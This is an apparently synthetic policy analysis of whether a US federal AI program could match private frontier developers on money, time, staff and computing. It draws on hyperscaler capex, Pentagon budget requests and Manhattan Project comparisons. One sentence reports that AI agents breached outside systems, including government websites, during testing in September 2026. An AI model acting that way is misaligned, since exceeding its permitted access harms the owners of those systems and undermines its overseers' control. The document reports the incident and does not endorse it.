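# Could a US government program outspend or out-staff private frontier AI developers?

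## The question and the argument behind it

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest capability yet reached. In the United States, private frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train all the publicly known ones. Some researchers and one congressional commission have proposed that the federal government take charge of this work, or predicted that it will. Others answer that the government lacks the means and can at most steer or delay the companies' work.

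Training means adjusting a model's parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the model gives good outputs on a very large body of examples, including text, code, images and, increasingly, practice tasks whose answers a computer can check. Researchers design the model and the training method, and specialized chips do the arithmetic. Developers measure that arithmetic in FLOP, the number of individual operations. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2. He thought another ten-thousandfold rise was possible by 2030. A run of that size would take the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia H100 chips, about 5 gigawatts of electricity (the demand of a city of a million people), and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. That many actual H100s, at roughly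 700 watts each, would draw more than 5 gigawatts, so the estimate assumes more efficient chips.

Belfield concluded that no university, open-source group or start-up could raise such sums, leaving only the largest technology companies and the developers in "compute partnerships" with them. Funding still broadly follows this pattern. Hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centers (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta), build much of the computing capacity, and developers not owned by a hyperscaler pay for it with investors' capital and customers' fees.

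### Where the idea came from

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) judged that a crash program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain) was "effectively beyond the means of the private sector". It loosely defined such a program as one with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects. The paper asked how anyone could tell when AGI had come within reach of a crash program, and compared that stage to a runway. Before the runway, extra money does little to speed progress, which depends on a few theoretical breakthroughs that must come in sequence. On the runway, the work divides into many engineering problems that people can attack in parallel, so extra money speeds it up. A state that recognized this stage might spend the same share of GDP as the United States did at the peak of the Manhattan Project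 and of Apollo, about 0.4%, or roughly $80 billion a year in 2020.

This assumption was reasonable in 2020, when no AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding and the computing for GPT-3, the most striking model of that year, had cost an estimated $12 million. Levin and Maas argued that if any group could make a convincing case that AGI was near, wealthy Silicon Valley investors would be investing far more heavily. They took the lack of such investment as evidence that the runway had not yet appeared. But their assumption could fail for the same reason, because investors can respond to the same signal as a state and don't need a vote in Congress. By 2024, Belfield was naming technology companies as the likely source of sums that Levin and Maas had expected only governments to spend.

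Their definition is also awkward because it can be read in two ways. If a Manhattan-scale effort means $80 billion a year, large companies can reach it. If it means ten to a hundred times what existing projects spend, the amount required rises with private spending, and a government would now need far more than anyone had in mind in 2020.

According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in Silicon Valley's AI scene had talked for years about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) before Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* brought the idea into the mainstream in June 2024. OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner, one of its researchers, that April. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays (*Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, The New Atlantis), so he had a financial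 interest in the trajectory he described.

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that "some form of government AGI project" would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress to appropriate trillions for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He argued for the project on grounds of security and control, saying that start-ups could not keep Chinese intelligence from stealing their models and that no chief executive should have sole command of something comparable to a weapon of mass destruction. A shortage of private money plays little part in his reasoning, since he expected models to be trained on clusters costing over $100 billion by 2027 or 2028 in any case. As a precedent for federal speed, he cited March 2020, when Congress went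 within weeks from near-indifference about the pandemic to appropriating more than 10% of GDP.

As of December 2026, the period in which Aschenbrenner forecast a government project has not ended. He expected frightening demonstrations, such as AI systems autonomously hacking critical systems, to push Washington toward one. Something similar has happened. In September 2026, AI companies disclosed that their agents had breached outside systems during testing, including government websites, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The White House responded with a voluntary accord, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. This counts only somewhat against the forecast, because Aschenbrenner also predicted that the government would be "incredibly late". The full-scale atomic bomb program also began more than two years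 after Einstein's letter to Roosevelt.

The official version of the idea came five months after the essays. Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China. On November 19, 2024 its twelve members unanimously sent Congress 32 recommendations. At the head of the list, in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), the Commission asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Commission attached no sum. It did make two concrete requests:

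- broad multiyear contracting authority, with funding, for the executive branch to use with leading AI, cloud and data center companies;
- a "DX rating" for items in the AI ecosystem, the highest priority in the system that moves government orders ahead of others in a supplier's queue.

So the program would have paid existing companies. Nothing in the text calls for a desert laboratory full of federal scientists.

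Much of the debate that followed was about whether the plan was wise. Semafor reported in *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025) that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and two co-authors had warned that a race for superintelligence could provoke a preemptive strike from China. It also reported that experts at RAND, a research institute, disputed the optimistic assumptions behind the alternative Schmidt and his co-authors proposed. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, found the nuclear comparison still ubiquitous in policy debate in September 2026. There was less discussion of how the government would run such a project. Aschenbrenner himself complained that hardly anyone had tried to work it out.

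Official attention has since gone elsewhere. The Commission's 2025 list began with a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes the AI proposals of November 2026, which concern chip exports and Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists data centers, frontier model safety, cybersecurity, workers' welfare, civil rights and national security as likely subjects of legislation in the Congress that meets in January. These priorities are evidence of what Washington wants to do, but they provide very little evidence of whether it could outspend or out-staff private developers.

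### Four designs

People who speak of a government AGI project may mean quite different arrangements. These can differ in who employs the researchers, who owns the computers, and who decides what to train.

- A laboratory staffed by civil servants. An agency owns or rents the machines, and the researchers are federal employees on federal pay scales. Aschenbrenner allowed that laboratory researchers might end up working for the military, but he did not expect it.
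- A federally directed project run by contractors. An agency sets the goal and pays, while a company or university employs the staff. The contractor-run national laboratories work this way. So does the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which Aschenbrenner offered as a likely model.
- A merger or takeover of private developers. The government combines existing firms, or acquires control of them, and directs the result. Aschenbrenner's joint venture of cloud companies, AI laboratories and government belongs here, since he expected it to be "functionally a project of the national security state".
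- A partnership in which firms keep control. Companies and government pool some resources, and the companies go on deciding what models they train. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, mentions one apparent case: several leading developers have committed $2.4 billion in computing power to the Genesis Mission, a federal program that applies AI to science. The resources there flow from the firms to the government.

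The Commission's multiyear contracts would be a contractor project if an agency specified the system it wanted, or a partnership if a company took the money and built what it would have built anyway. Belfield's own proposal is a US-led partnership with allied countries that would start with a pilot, gradually increase investment, and later absorb the remaining projects, at which point it would look much like a merger.

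A state program here means an effort that the federal government both funds and directs. It can be a laboratory staffed by civil servants, a project carried out by contractors, or a merged venture under federal direction. The term does not include partnerships that leave firms in control.

### Leading, redirecting and slowing

A government leads when it decides what to develop and produces more capable models than any private developer. Aschenbrenner's hypothetical Project, with Washington "at the helm", is an example. A federal model a year behind the best private models might be very useful to the military or to scientists, but it would not put the government in the lead.

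A government redirects private developers when it changes what they build, for whom, or under what conditions, without developing the models itself. On September 29, 2026, leading developers signed an accord with President Trump. According to Townhall, they agreed to embed third-party evaluators in their laboratories. The accord changes the conditions of development to the extent that the firms honor it.

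Slowing means delaying or stopping private training or release. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is a blunt proposal to do this. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a system above 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. By Belfield's figure, GPT-4 was already at twice that threshold. Neither chamber has passed the bill, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won majorities in both chambers, but sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill in January, and Trump's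 Executive Order 14409 rejects even mandatory licensing before release. A company's own decision to stop, such as OpenAI's September pause in training its most capable models, doesn't count as slowing here because no government ordered it.

### The argument in premises

The case that Washington could not lead runs as follows.

1. To lead, a state program must at least match the resources of a leading private developer, at about the same time.
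2. Washington cannot supply the money.
3. Even if it could, it could not supply the money in time.
4. It cannot hire the people.
5. It cannot provide the computers.
6. So Washington cannot lead. It can only redirect and slow what private developers do.

Together with premise 1, any one of the premises about money, time, people and computers is enough to rule out a government lead. A critic therefore has to defeat all four or reject premise 1. The argument may be weaker than this suggests, because the four premises are not independent. With enough money early enough, the government could buy computers and hire many people. Each premise also has a weak reading (Washington does not do this under present budgets and pay rules) and a strong one (it could not do it even if Congress changed them), and the conclusion needs the strong one.

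Premise 1 refers to one developer. To lead, a program would have to be ahead of every private developer, but because rivals largely duplicate one another's work, it would need to match only the resources of the best-resourced one, not the industry's total. It would also save some money by having no commercial customers to serve, though the amount is hard to estimate. Townhall cites an unattributed estimate that developers use less than 40% of their computing power to run their systems for users, which suggests that most of the cost would remain. Industry-wide spending still matters indirectly. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, so a federal program would compete with private developers for the same suppliers, and it would have to catch up as well as keep pace.

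One might reject premise 1 altogether, because it assumes that resources largely determine who is ahead. Belfield says his own scenarios become much less relevant if scaling stops working or if algorithms improve enough to make huge clusters unnecessary. Levin and Maas likewise allowed for a world with no runway, in which a single discovery completes the job at almost no cost. In such a world, the money premise would matter much less and the hiring premise perhaps more. Congress could also get around premise 1 by pausing private training but exempting a federal program. The program could then lead with far fewer resources, because its competitors would have slowed down.

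How far the remaining premises apply depends on the design.

| Design | Money | Time | People | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil-service laboratory | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Contractor-run project | Applies | Partly escapes | Largely escapes | Partly escapes |
| Merger or takeover | Depends on the terms | Largely escapes | Escapes if staff stay | Escapes |
| Partnership, firms in control | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |

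A contractor can pay its researchers outside the civil-service scales, so the hiring premise is much weaker against that design. The contractor may also already have data centers. Congress would still have to find the money. The Commission's two requests would address the gaps fairly well. Multiyear authority would let an agency commit to several years of work at once, and a DX rating would give its chip orders priority.

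None of the argument's premises applies to the partnership, but only because the firms still supply nearly everything. The firms also still decide what to train, so the government does not lead, and the argument's conclusion holds.

The argument does not rule out the remaining design, a merger or takeover, because its premises describe a program that Washington builds alongside the private developers. A government that took control of a leading developer would acquire its staff, its models, and its data centers or the leases on them, so it would not have to match them from scratch. Whether the money premise held would then depend on the terms. In a purchase, the government would pay for the company instead of for construction. If firms joined a venture and kept funding it, the Treasury might pay little. To rule out this design, the argument must also show that Washington lacks the legal power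 to take control or that the researchers would leave if it did.

The second half of the conclusion also needs its own support, because being unable to lead does not give a government the power to redirect or slow anyone.

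## What firms and the federal government spend on AI now

Whether the US government could match a leading private AI developer depends partly on how much that developer spends. The easiest figures to find cover a broader group, the hyperscalers, which report their capital expenditure (capex) every quarter. Capex covers long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment, but not wages or running costs. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent) had combined capex of over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier.

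| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Capex planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | $720–740 billion |

Fitzgerald quotes Amazon and Alphabet on their plans. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, gives the same quarterly figure for Alphabet and attributes Microsoft's plan to its chief financial officer, Amy Hood. Amazon's figures in the two columns aren't fully comparable, because its quarterly figure appears to include finance leases (long rentals that accountants treat like purchases), while its plan covers only cash spending.

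The companies have raised their spending plans for 2026 by roughly $80 billion since January, when Fitzgerald's total stood at a little over $640 billion. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Alphabet expects a significant increase, but neither gives a figure in the guidance he quotes. Fitzgerald guesses that the combined total will likely reach a trillion dollars that year, barring a serious slowdown in the AI market.

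Spending may not keep rising at this rate. Free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and capex, was negative in the quarter at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Over twelve months the four companies' combined free cash flow fell by 70%, to $62 billion. Amazon told analysts "We can fund this plan", and it may well be right, but companies with little spare cash depend more on investors' patience. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity.

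Annual capex is also different from what a company has promised to pay later. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion in leases that had not yet started and other obligations. These run over several years and include energy and inventory as well as computers. Part of that money will appear in capex as the company pays for equipment, so adding the commitments to several years of capex would count some dollars twice.

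### From four companies to one developer

The $730 billion hyperscaler total overstates what the government would have to match. Premise 1 requires a match with only one developer, and the total covers four companies that do a great deal besides training frontier models.

Only $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in the third quarter went to Amazon Web Services, its cloud division. Some of that serves ordinary customers who want storage, databases and networking, which Amazon says they use more as they spend more on AI. Alphabet says the vast majority of its capex goes to technical infrastructure that supports its AI investments, but that infrastructure has to serve both Google Cloud, whose revenue more than doubled in a year, and the researchers who train Google's models. Meta did not build its business on renting out computers, but it needs them for advertising, social media and running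 its AI model Muse for users, which it describes as very compute-intensive.

Capex also excludes some costs that a developer bears, such as wages, electricity and data, and it may exclude buildings that somebody else owns. Meta has a 20% share in data center projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion. It will lease the finished facilities in Louisiana from 2029 and in Texas from 2028. Fitzgerald wasn't sure whether Meta's share of the construction cost would appear in its reported capex. A developer that rents nearly all its computers, as independent ones largely do, could spend tens of billions a year on computing and report very little capex, because the landlord records the purchase. Adding the developer's rent to the landlord's capex would again count the same machines twice.

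Hyperscalers' capex figures don isolate the cost of research and training, which a federal program would have to match. Alphabet, for example, breaks its capex down by type of asset. But we can make a rough estimate from the size of the computing cluster that a program would need. If the program needed a $100 billion cluster, roughly the size Aschenbrenner forecast, and built it over two years, its capital spending would be $50 billion a year.

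The annual cost of using the cluster is much lower, because the equipment lasts for several years. Alphabet put about 65% of its third-quarter infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and 35% into data centers, with useful lives of seven to forty years. With the same mix, a $100 billion cluster loses value at the following rate:

- servers and networking: $65 billion ÷ 6 years = about $10.8 billion a year;
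- buildings and their equipment: $35 billion ÷ 7 to 40 years = about $0.9–5 billion a year.

That makes roughly $12–16 billion a year. An agency that rented such a cluster would have to cover this amount plus electricity, staff, interest and the owner's profit. To lead, a program would probably have to replace its chips sooner than an ordinary cloud business does. If servers were good enough for frontier training for only three years, the annual figure would be $23–27 billion.

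Meta's spending plan for 2026, which has a midpoint of $140 billion, allows a rough check. Townhall's unattributed estimate of the computing power used to serve users would leave at least 60% for research and training, or $84 billion of Meta's spending. This probably overstates Meta's frontier work, because some of that spending also supports advertisements and social media.

Both calculations are rough, but they suggest that a developer that builds everything itself would spend perhaps $50–85 billion a year on construction for research and training. That is around a tenth of what the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. It is an enormous sum for a federal research program, but small enough that one large appropriation could make a visible difference.

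### The Pentagon's AI request

The president requests federal money, and Congress appropriates it, which gives an agency budget authority, or permission to commit the money. The agency obligates the money by signing a contract or making some other binding commitment. The Treasury later pays the bill, and this payment is called an outlay. Only outlays correspond to the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter.

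Civilian agencies also fund AI research, including through the Genesis Mission, but the federal sum closest to what the companies spend is in the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, reports that the request includes $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, the systems that connect commanders, sensors and weapons across the armed services. Of this, $46 billion is for a multi-year effort to build a "sovereign AI arsenal", where "sovereign" means that the government would own or directly control the computers instead of depending on commercial clouds.

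Some coverage gave a much smaller number. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* treated $4.2 billion as the whole program. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, resolves the difference. The $46 billion consists of three budget lines:

- $29.5 billion for procurement by the Office of the Secretary of Defense;
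- $12.3 billion for operation and maintenance at the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the military's computing and networks;
- $4.2 billion for procurement by the same agency.

Defence Blog used the Pentagon's procurement tables, where only the $4.2 billion has a line named "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure". The $29.5 billion is under the generic heading "Major Equipment, OSD", and operation and maintenance is a separate kind of appropriation. So both numbers are genuine, but the $4.2 billion covers about an eleventh of the request.

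The names are also confusing, because DefenseScoop uses "AI Arsenal initiative" for the $29.5 billion part, while MeriTalk uses almost the same name for all $46 billion. The $29.5 billion would pay for AI supercomputers and the computing infrastructure to power them. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official describing it as "foundational, government-owned AI infrastructure" that would also increase federal buying power.

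The Department of War says the military has been buying disconnected clusters of graphics processors (the chips that do most AI computing) as needs arose, and that this is inefficient and unsustainable. It wants a shared system instead. The money would pay for a central computing backbone, regional centers inside and outside the continental United States, and small computing units in containers that forces could take into the field. Part of the money would go into facilities that contractors own and operate.

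The department mentions "a strategic training core", so some of the requested machines would train models of some kind. But it does not say how much of the equipment would be for training models and how much for running them, and it does not name a frontier model as a goal. Computers next to regional military commands would be useful for running models in secret operations but much less useful for one enormous training run. The request would therefore give the government some of the equipment that a state program needs without setting up the program.

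The other AI lines are smaller or serve other purposes. These figures overlap, so they should not be added up.

| Pentagon line | Requested for fiscal 2027 | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | $46.0 billion | Data centers, chips and their operation |
| Rest of the AI and joint command and control total | $12.5 billion | Includes the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network |
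| AI-enabled deterrence | $2.4 billion | Classified |
| AI pace-setting projects | $0.5 billion | Automation in cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance |
| National Security Investment Fund | $1.0 billion | Investments in many sectors, with AI hardware as one |
| Autonomous warfare | $54.6 billion | Mostly drones, drone defenses and logistics |

Every figure in the table is a request. Defence Blog found no fiscal 2025 spending and no fiscal 2026 appropriation for the named sovereign AI line. The autonomous warfare office did have a fiscal 2026 appropriation of $225.9 million.

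### What Congress has done with the request

The Pentagon asked for all $46 billion for the sovereign AI program as mandatory money in a reconciliation bill. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending laws by simple majority. Most defense money is discretionary, so Congress provides it in annual appropriations acts, which a Senate minority can block with a filibuster. The program made up about 13% of the $350 billion reconciliation request for defense.

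In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, acting Pentagon comptroller Jules Hurst gives three reasons for this route: it allows more freedom over when to commit the money, the Pentagon prefers to pay for one-time increases this way, and the technology changes quickly. These reasons fit AI computing reasonably well, since an agency that has to commit its money by a fixed date may end up buying chips shortly before a better generation arrives. Republicans used the same procedure in the previous budget cycle to approve roughly $150 billion in additional defense funding.

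Lawmakers in the president's own party still disliked it. The House Appropriations Committee called the approach "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate's annual defense authorization bill left out the $350 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The omission matters less than it might seem, because an authorization bill sets policy and recommends funding levels but does not provide money.

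House Republicans then planned a much smaller reconciliation bill, with $60 billion for defense. That was slightly less than the administration wanted for the costs of the Iran war alone, according to Defense Daily's *House Republicans’ Blueprint For Reconciliation 3.0 Includes $60 Billion For Defense*, so it would have left little or no room for AI data centers. The House adopted the blueprint in July, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. A blueprint only permits committees to write a bill, and in mid-October there was still no negotiated bill. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth nonetheless promised to pursue at least $350 billion "regardless of what happens in the midterms", as quoted in Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026).

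After Democrats won both chambers in November, President Trump urged the Senate to act "IMMEDIATELY" on a $350 billion defense reconciliation bill, before the majorities change in January. Defense Daily's *Trump Urges Senate To Move ‘Immediately’ On $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill* described its prospects as tenuous, with few working days left and stopgap government funding due to expire on December 11. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations panel, saw no way for the bill to pass. From January, any reconciliation bill would need Democratic votes.

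Part of the money could also survive through regular appropriations. A bill that the Senate Appropriations Committee released in November would move nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request there, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The article lists Golden Dome (a missile defense system), autonomous systems and munitions contracts among the programs that would benefit. It doesn't say whether any sovereign AI money moved, but its figures put a limit on the amount. The bill has $40.6 billion for new multiyear munitions contracts, which the administration had sought through reconciliation, and about $9 billion more for Golden Dome than the administration's discretionary request. These take up about $50 billion of the $69 billion, leaving at most about $19 billion for AI infrastructure, and probably far less, since drones and space programs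 also got some of the remainder.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists areas where the committee wants to add $92 billion to the discretionary request: munitions, drones, missile defense, new weapons platforms, nuclear and other strategic forces, shipbuilding, readiness and alliances. The list doesn't suggest that AI infrastructure was a priority, but it is open-ended, so the committee may still have given AI computing some of the money.

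The committee's objections to the reconciliation route are more informative. It argues that one-time money gives suppliers no steady signal to invest. Continuing resolutions, the stopgap bills that mostly repeat last year's funding, do not extend programs paid for by reconciliation. And almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation money, agencies had obligated only half of it. That slow pace weakens Hurst's case for flexibility, although an agency that is free to wait will naturally commit money more slowly.

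By mid-November, Congress had enacted none of the $46 billion through reconciliation, and it was still unclear whether the regular appropriations bills would fund it. This supports the weak reading of the money premise, that Washington does not currently pay for anything like a frontier developer's research. It offers less support for the strong reading, because the published objections concern the procedure and the steadiness of funding, and Congress does not seem to have debated government-owned AI computing on its merits and rejected it. An administration that requested the same program in its ordinary budget would have avoided the main objections, though it would have had to find room for it among other defense programs.

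### Why the autonomous-warfare money is mostly not for AI models

The largest budget request that could pass for a federal AI program is $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over Replicator, a Biden-era effort to acquire thousands of cheap drones. The request is about 240 times the group's fiscal 2026 budget. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes the increase as apparently the largest year-over-year increase for any defense program or office. About $1 billion of the request is ordinary discretionary money, and the other $53.6 billion depends on reconciliation.

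All $53.6 billion sits in a research and development account, and somebody who counts federal research by account would take it for an immense investment in AI research. The Department of War's breakdown gives a different picture:

- $16.9 billion to buy unmanned aircraft, vehicles and vessels and to encourage manufacturers to make more;
- $14.4 billion for defenses against enemy drones, including protection for more than 250 sites;
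- $13.5 billion for a logistics network, with leased sites and thousands of container platforms;
- $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", the software, interfaces and controls that let unmanned systems work together;
- $4.3 billion for operators, exercises, integration and upkeep.

Software for autonomy gets about 8% of the total. Drones get about a third, and most of the rest goes to defending against drones or moving supplies. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who directs force structure and resources for the military's Joint Staff, confirmed that research money can pay for hardware, typically as long as the Pentagon isn't buying a large lot of one item. That makes sense for a technology that changes with each batch, but it also makes the account's name a poor guide to what the money buys.

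Even the $4.5 billion has little to do with frontier models. A drone that has to recognize a target or keep its place in a swarm needs software that runs on modest hardware, often with a poor connection. Its developers may write code with a frontier model or adapt a smaller model for the drone, but they are not trying to build the most capable general-purpose system. The federal government could lead in autonomous weapons while private companies stayed ahead in frontier AI.

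The same problem affects any total of federal AI research. In the reconciliation request, the research lines closest to AI development are collaborative autonomy, AI-enabled deterrence and the pace-setting projects. They total $7.4 billion, and one of them is classified. The much larger sum for AI computers is not in a research account. Everything with "AI" or "autonomous" in its description would total more than $100 billion, most of it for data centers, drones and drone defenses, and research on the models themselves would be a small fraction of that. Neither figure would include civilian research.

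### A comparison of spending on equipment

The fairest comparison matches similar purchases over similar periods. Of the $46 billion, the two procurement lines, which total $33.7 billion, are closest to corporate capex. The $12.3 billion for operation and maintenance resembles a company's running costs, though some of it may pay for computers that contractors own. The Pentagon describes the program as multi-year but has not published a schedule, so the table shows two possible rates of spending.

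| Builder and purpose | Capital spending per year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, all purposes | $195–205 billion | Planned for 2026, about two-thirds spent by September |
| Meta, all purposes | $135–145 billion | Planned for 2026, about 60% spent by September |
| One developer's research and training | perhaps $50–85 billion | Rough estimate from the calculations above |
| Sovereign AI equipment, committed in one year | $33.7 billion | Requested, not enacted through reconciliation |
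| Sovereign AI equipment, spread over three years | $11.2 billion | Requested, not enacted through reconciliation |

If Congress had provided all the procurement money and the Pentagon had committed it within a year, the total would have equaled 40–67% of one developer's estimated construction spending for that year. The government would have needed a similar amount or more the next year. Spread over three years, the annual amount would have been 13–22% of the same estimate. In either case, the military would want many of the machines for running models, so a smaller share would be available for frontier training. The gap is large, but much smaller than the sixteenfold gap between the $46 billion request and the four hyperscalers' combined capex.

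Classified spending could change the federal figures in the table. The Department of War publishes the $2.4 billion total for AI-enabled deterrence but withholds the details, and it says more information on the drone program is available at a higher classification. Neither of these is large enough, or of the right kind, to conceal a frontier developer. The intelligence agencies are harder to assess because the government does not publish program-by-program accounts of what they buy. They have obvious uses for AI and may well be spending billions on models and secure computing that appear in none of these figures. But a secret program that trained frontier models would have to buy chips and electricity on the scale Belfield described, and a classified budget would not hide purchases that large from the suppliers.

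## How much the federal government could spend if it chose to

The Pentagon's request shows what one administration wanted for military computing, but the strong reading of the money premise depends on what Congress could provide. In fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, the federal government spent $7.4 trillion and took in $5.4 trillion, according to *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%* (Ma, 2026). The $50–85 billion a year that a leading developer might spend on construction for research and training equals only about 0.7–1.1% of that federal spending. Net interest on the federal debt rose by nearly $80 billion in the same year, to $1.05 trillion, and the increase did not require a vote.

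Funding for discretionary research is much harder to secure than funding for interest payments, so Congress's past spending on single technical projects is a useful guide to what it might spend on an AI program.

### The atomic bomb and the Moon landings

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Apollo cost $19.4 billion over fourteen fiscal years, or $98 billion in 2008 dollars. These figures come from a 2009 Congressional Research Service study, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Annual spending on each project peaked at about 0.4% of GDP. Both totals look small beside the AI industry even after adjusting for inflation, partly because the American economy was much smaller then.

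In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) converted such shares into modern dollars for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI. They put the Manhattan Project's peak at 0.4% of GDP, equivalent to $122 billion a year in July 2025, and the Apollo-era peak at 0.8%, or $244 billion. The second figure covers all of NASA, not just Apollo. The Congressional Research Service counts $3.0 billion for Apollo out of NASA's $4.5 billion in fiscal 1966. If Apollo alone was 0.4% of GDP, that ratio would put the whole agency nearer 0.6%, so 0.8% may be a little high, though it still works as a generous upper benchmark.

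GDP has since grown, reaching an annual rate of $33.01 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Equibles' data page *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*. The government later revised growth upward, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026), but the total is still about $33 trillion.

| Annual spending | Share of GDP | At mid-2025 GDP | At late-2026 GDP |
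|---|---|---|---|
| One developer's construction for research and training (rough estimate) | 0.15–0.26% | | $50–85 billion |
| Manhattan Project, or Apollo alone, at its peak | 0.4% | $122 billion | $132 billion |
| All of NASA at its peak, by Berg and Ho's figure | 0.8% | $244 billion | $264 billion |
| Four hyperscalers' plans for 2026 | 2.2% | | $720–740 billion |

This year, the four hyperscalers plan to spend about six times Berg and Ho's Manhattan figure, and three times their NASA figure, on equipment and buildings. Updating those figures to current GDP lowers the multiples to 5.5 and 2.8. Amazon alone plans to spend about $220 billion, which is well above the Manhattan figure and not far below the NASA figure.

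Matching a single developer would be much easier. Its estimated construction spending is between two-fifths and two-thirds of what the Manhattan Project's share of the economy would amount to today. The comparison is slightly less favorable when measured against the federal budget. The Manhattan Project took 1.0% of federal outlays in its peak year and Apollo took 2.2%, which would be $74 billion and $163 billion today. The Manhattan figure is smaller on this measure because wartime federal spending was about 40% of the economy, compared with 23% now. Even so, $74 billion would cover most of the estimated range for one developer.

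### From dollars to a training run

Berg and Ho also asked how large a model a government-initiated project could train if it pooled private computing resources and spent the same share of GDP as the historical programs. They assumed political support and ample money, and looked mainly at physical limits.

1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years. Hardware takes 80% of this, or about $195 billion a year.
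2. A dollar spent on H100 chips buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second at 16-bit precision (each number takes up 16 binary digits). The chips available for a dollar improve by 30% a year, so the three years together buy 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 times as much computing as the first year alone. That makes a peak speed of about 1.7 × 10²² operations per second, equivalent to roughly 17 million H100s.
3. Training at 8-bit precision doubles the speed, but a real training run achieves only about 40% of the theoretical maximum. The effective speed is therefore about 1.4 × 10²² operations per second.
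4. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds. Multiplying the two gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

As a check, Berg and Ho counted chips from the supply side. They extrapolated Nvidia's revenue from AI hardware, took the American share, and arrived at about $230 billion of hardware a year and a total of 27 million H100-equivalents. They estimate that these chips would produce about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. At the precision and 40% utilization used in the first calculation, the chips would produce closer to 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and reaching 3 × 10²⁹ would require about 65% utilization. The error matters little because their headline result, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, is close to the corrected figure. A training run of that size would be almost 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's.

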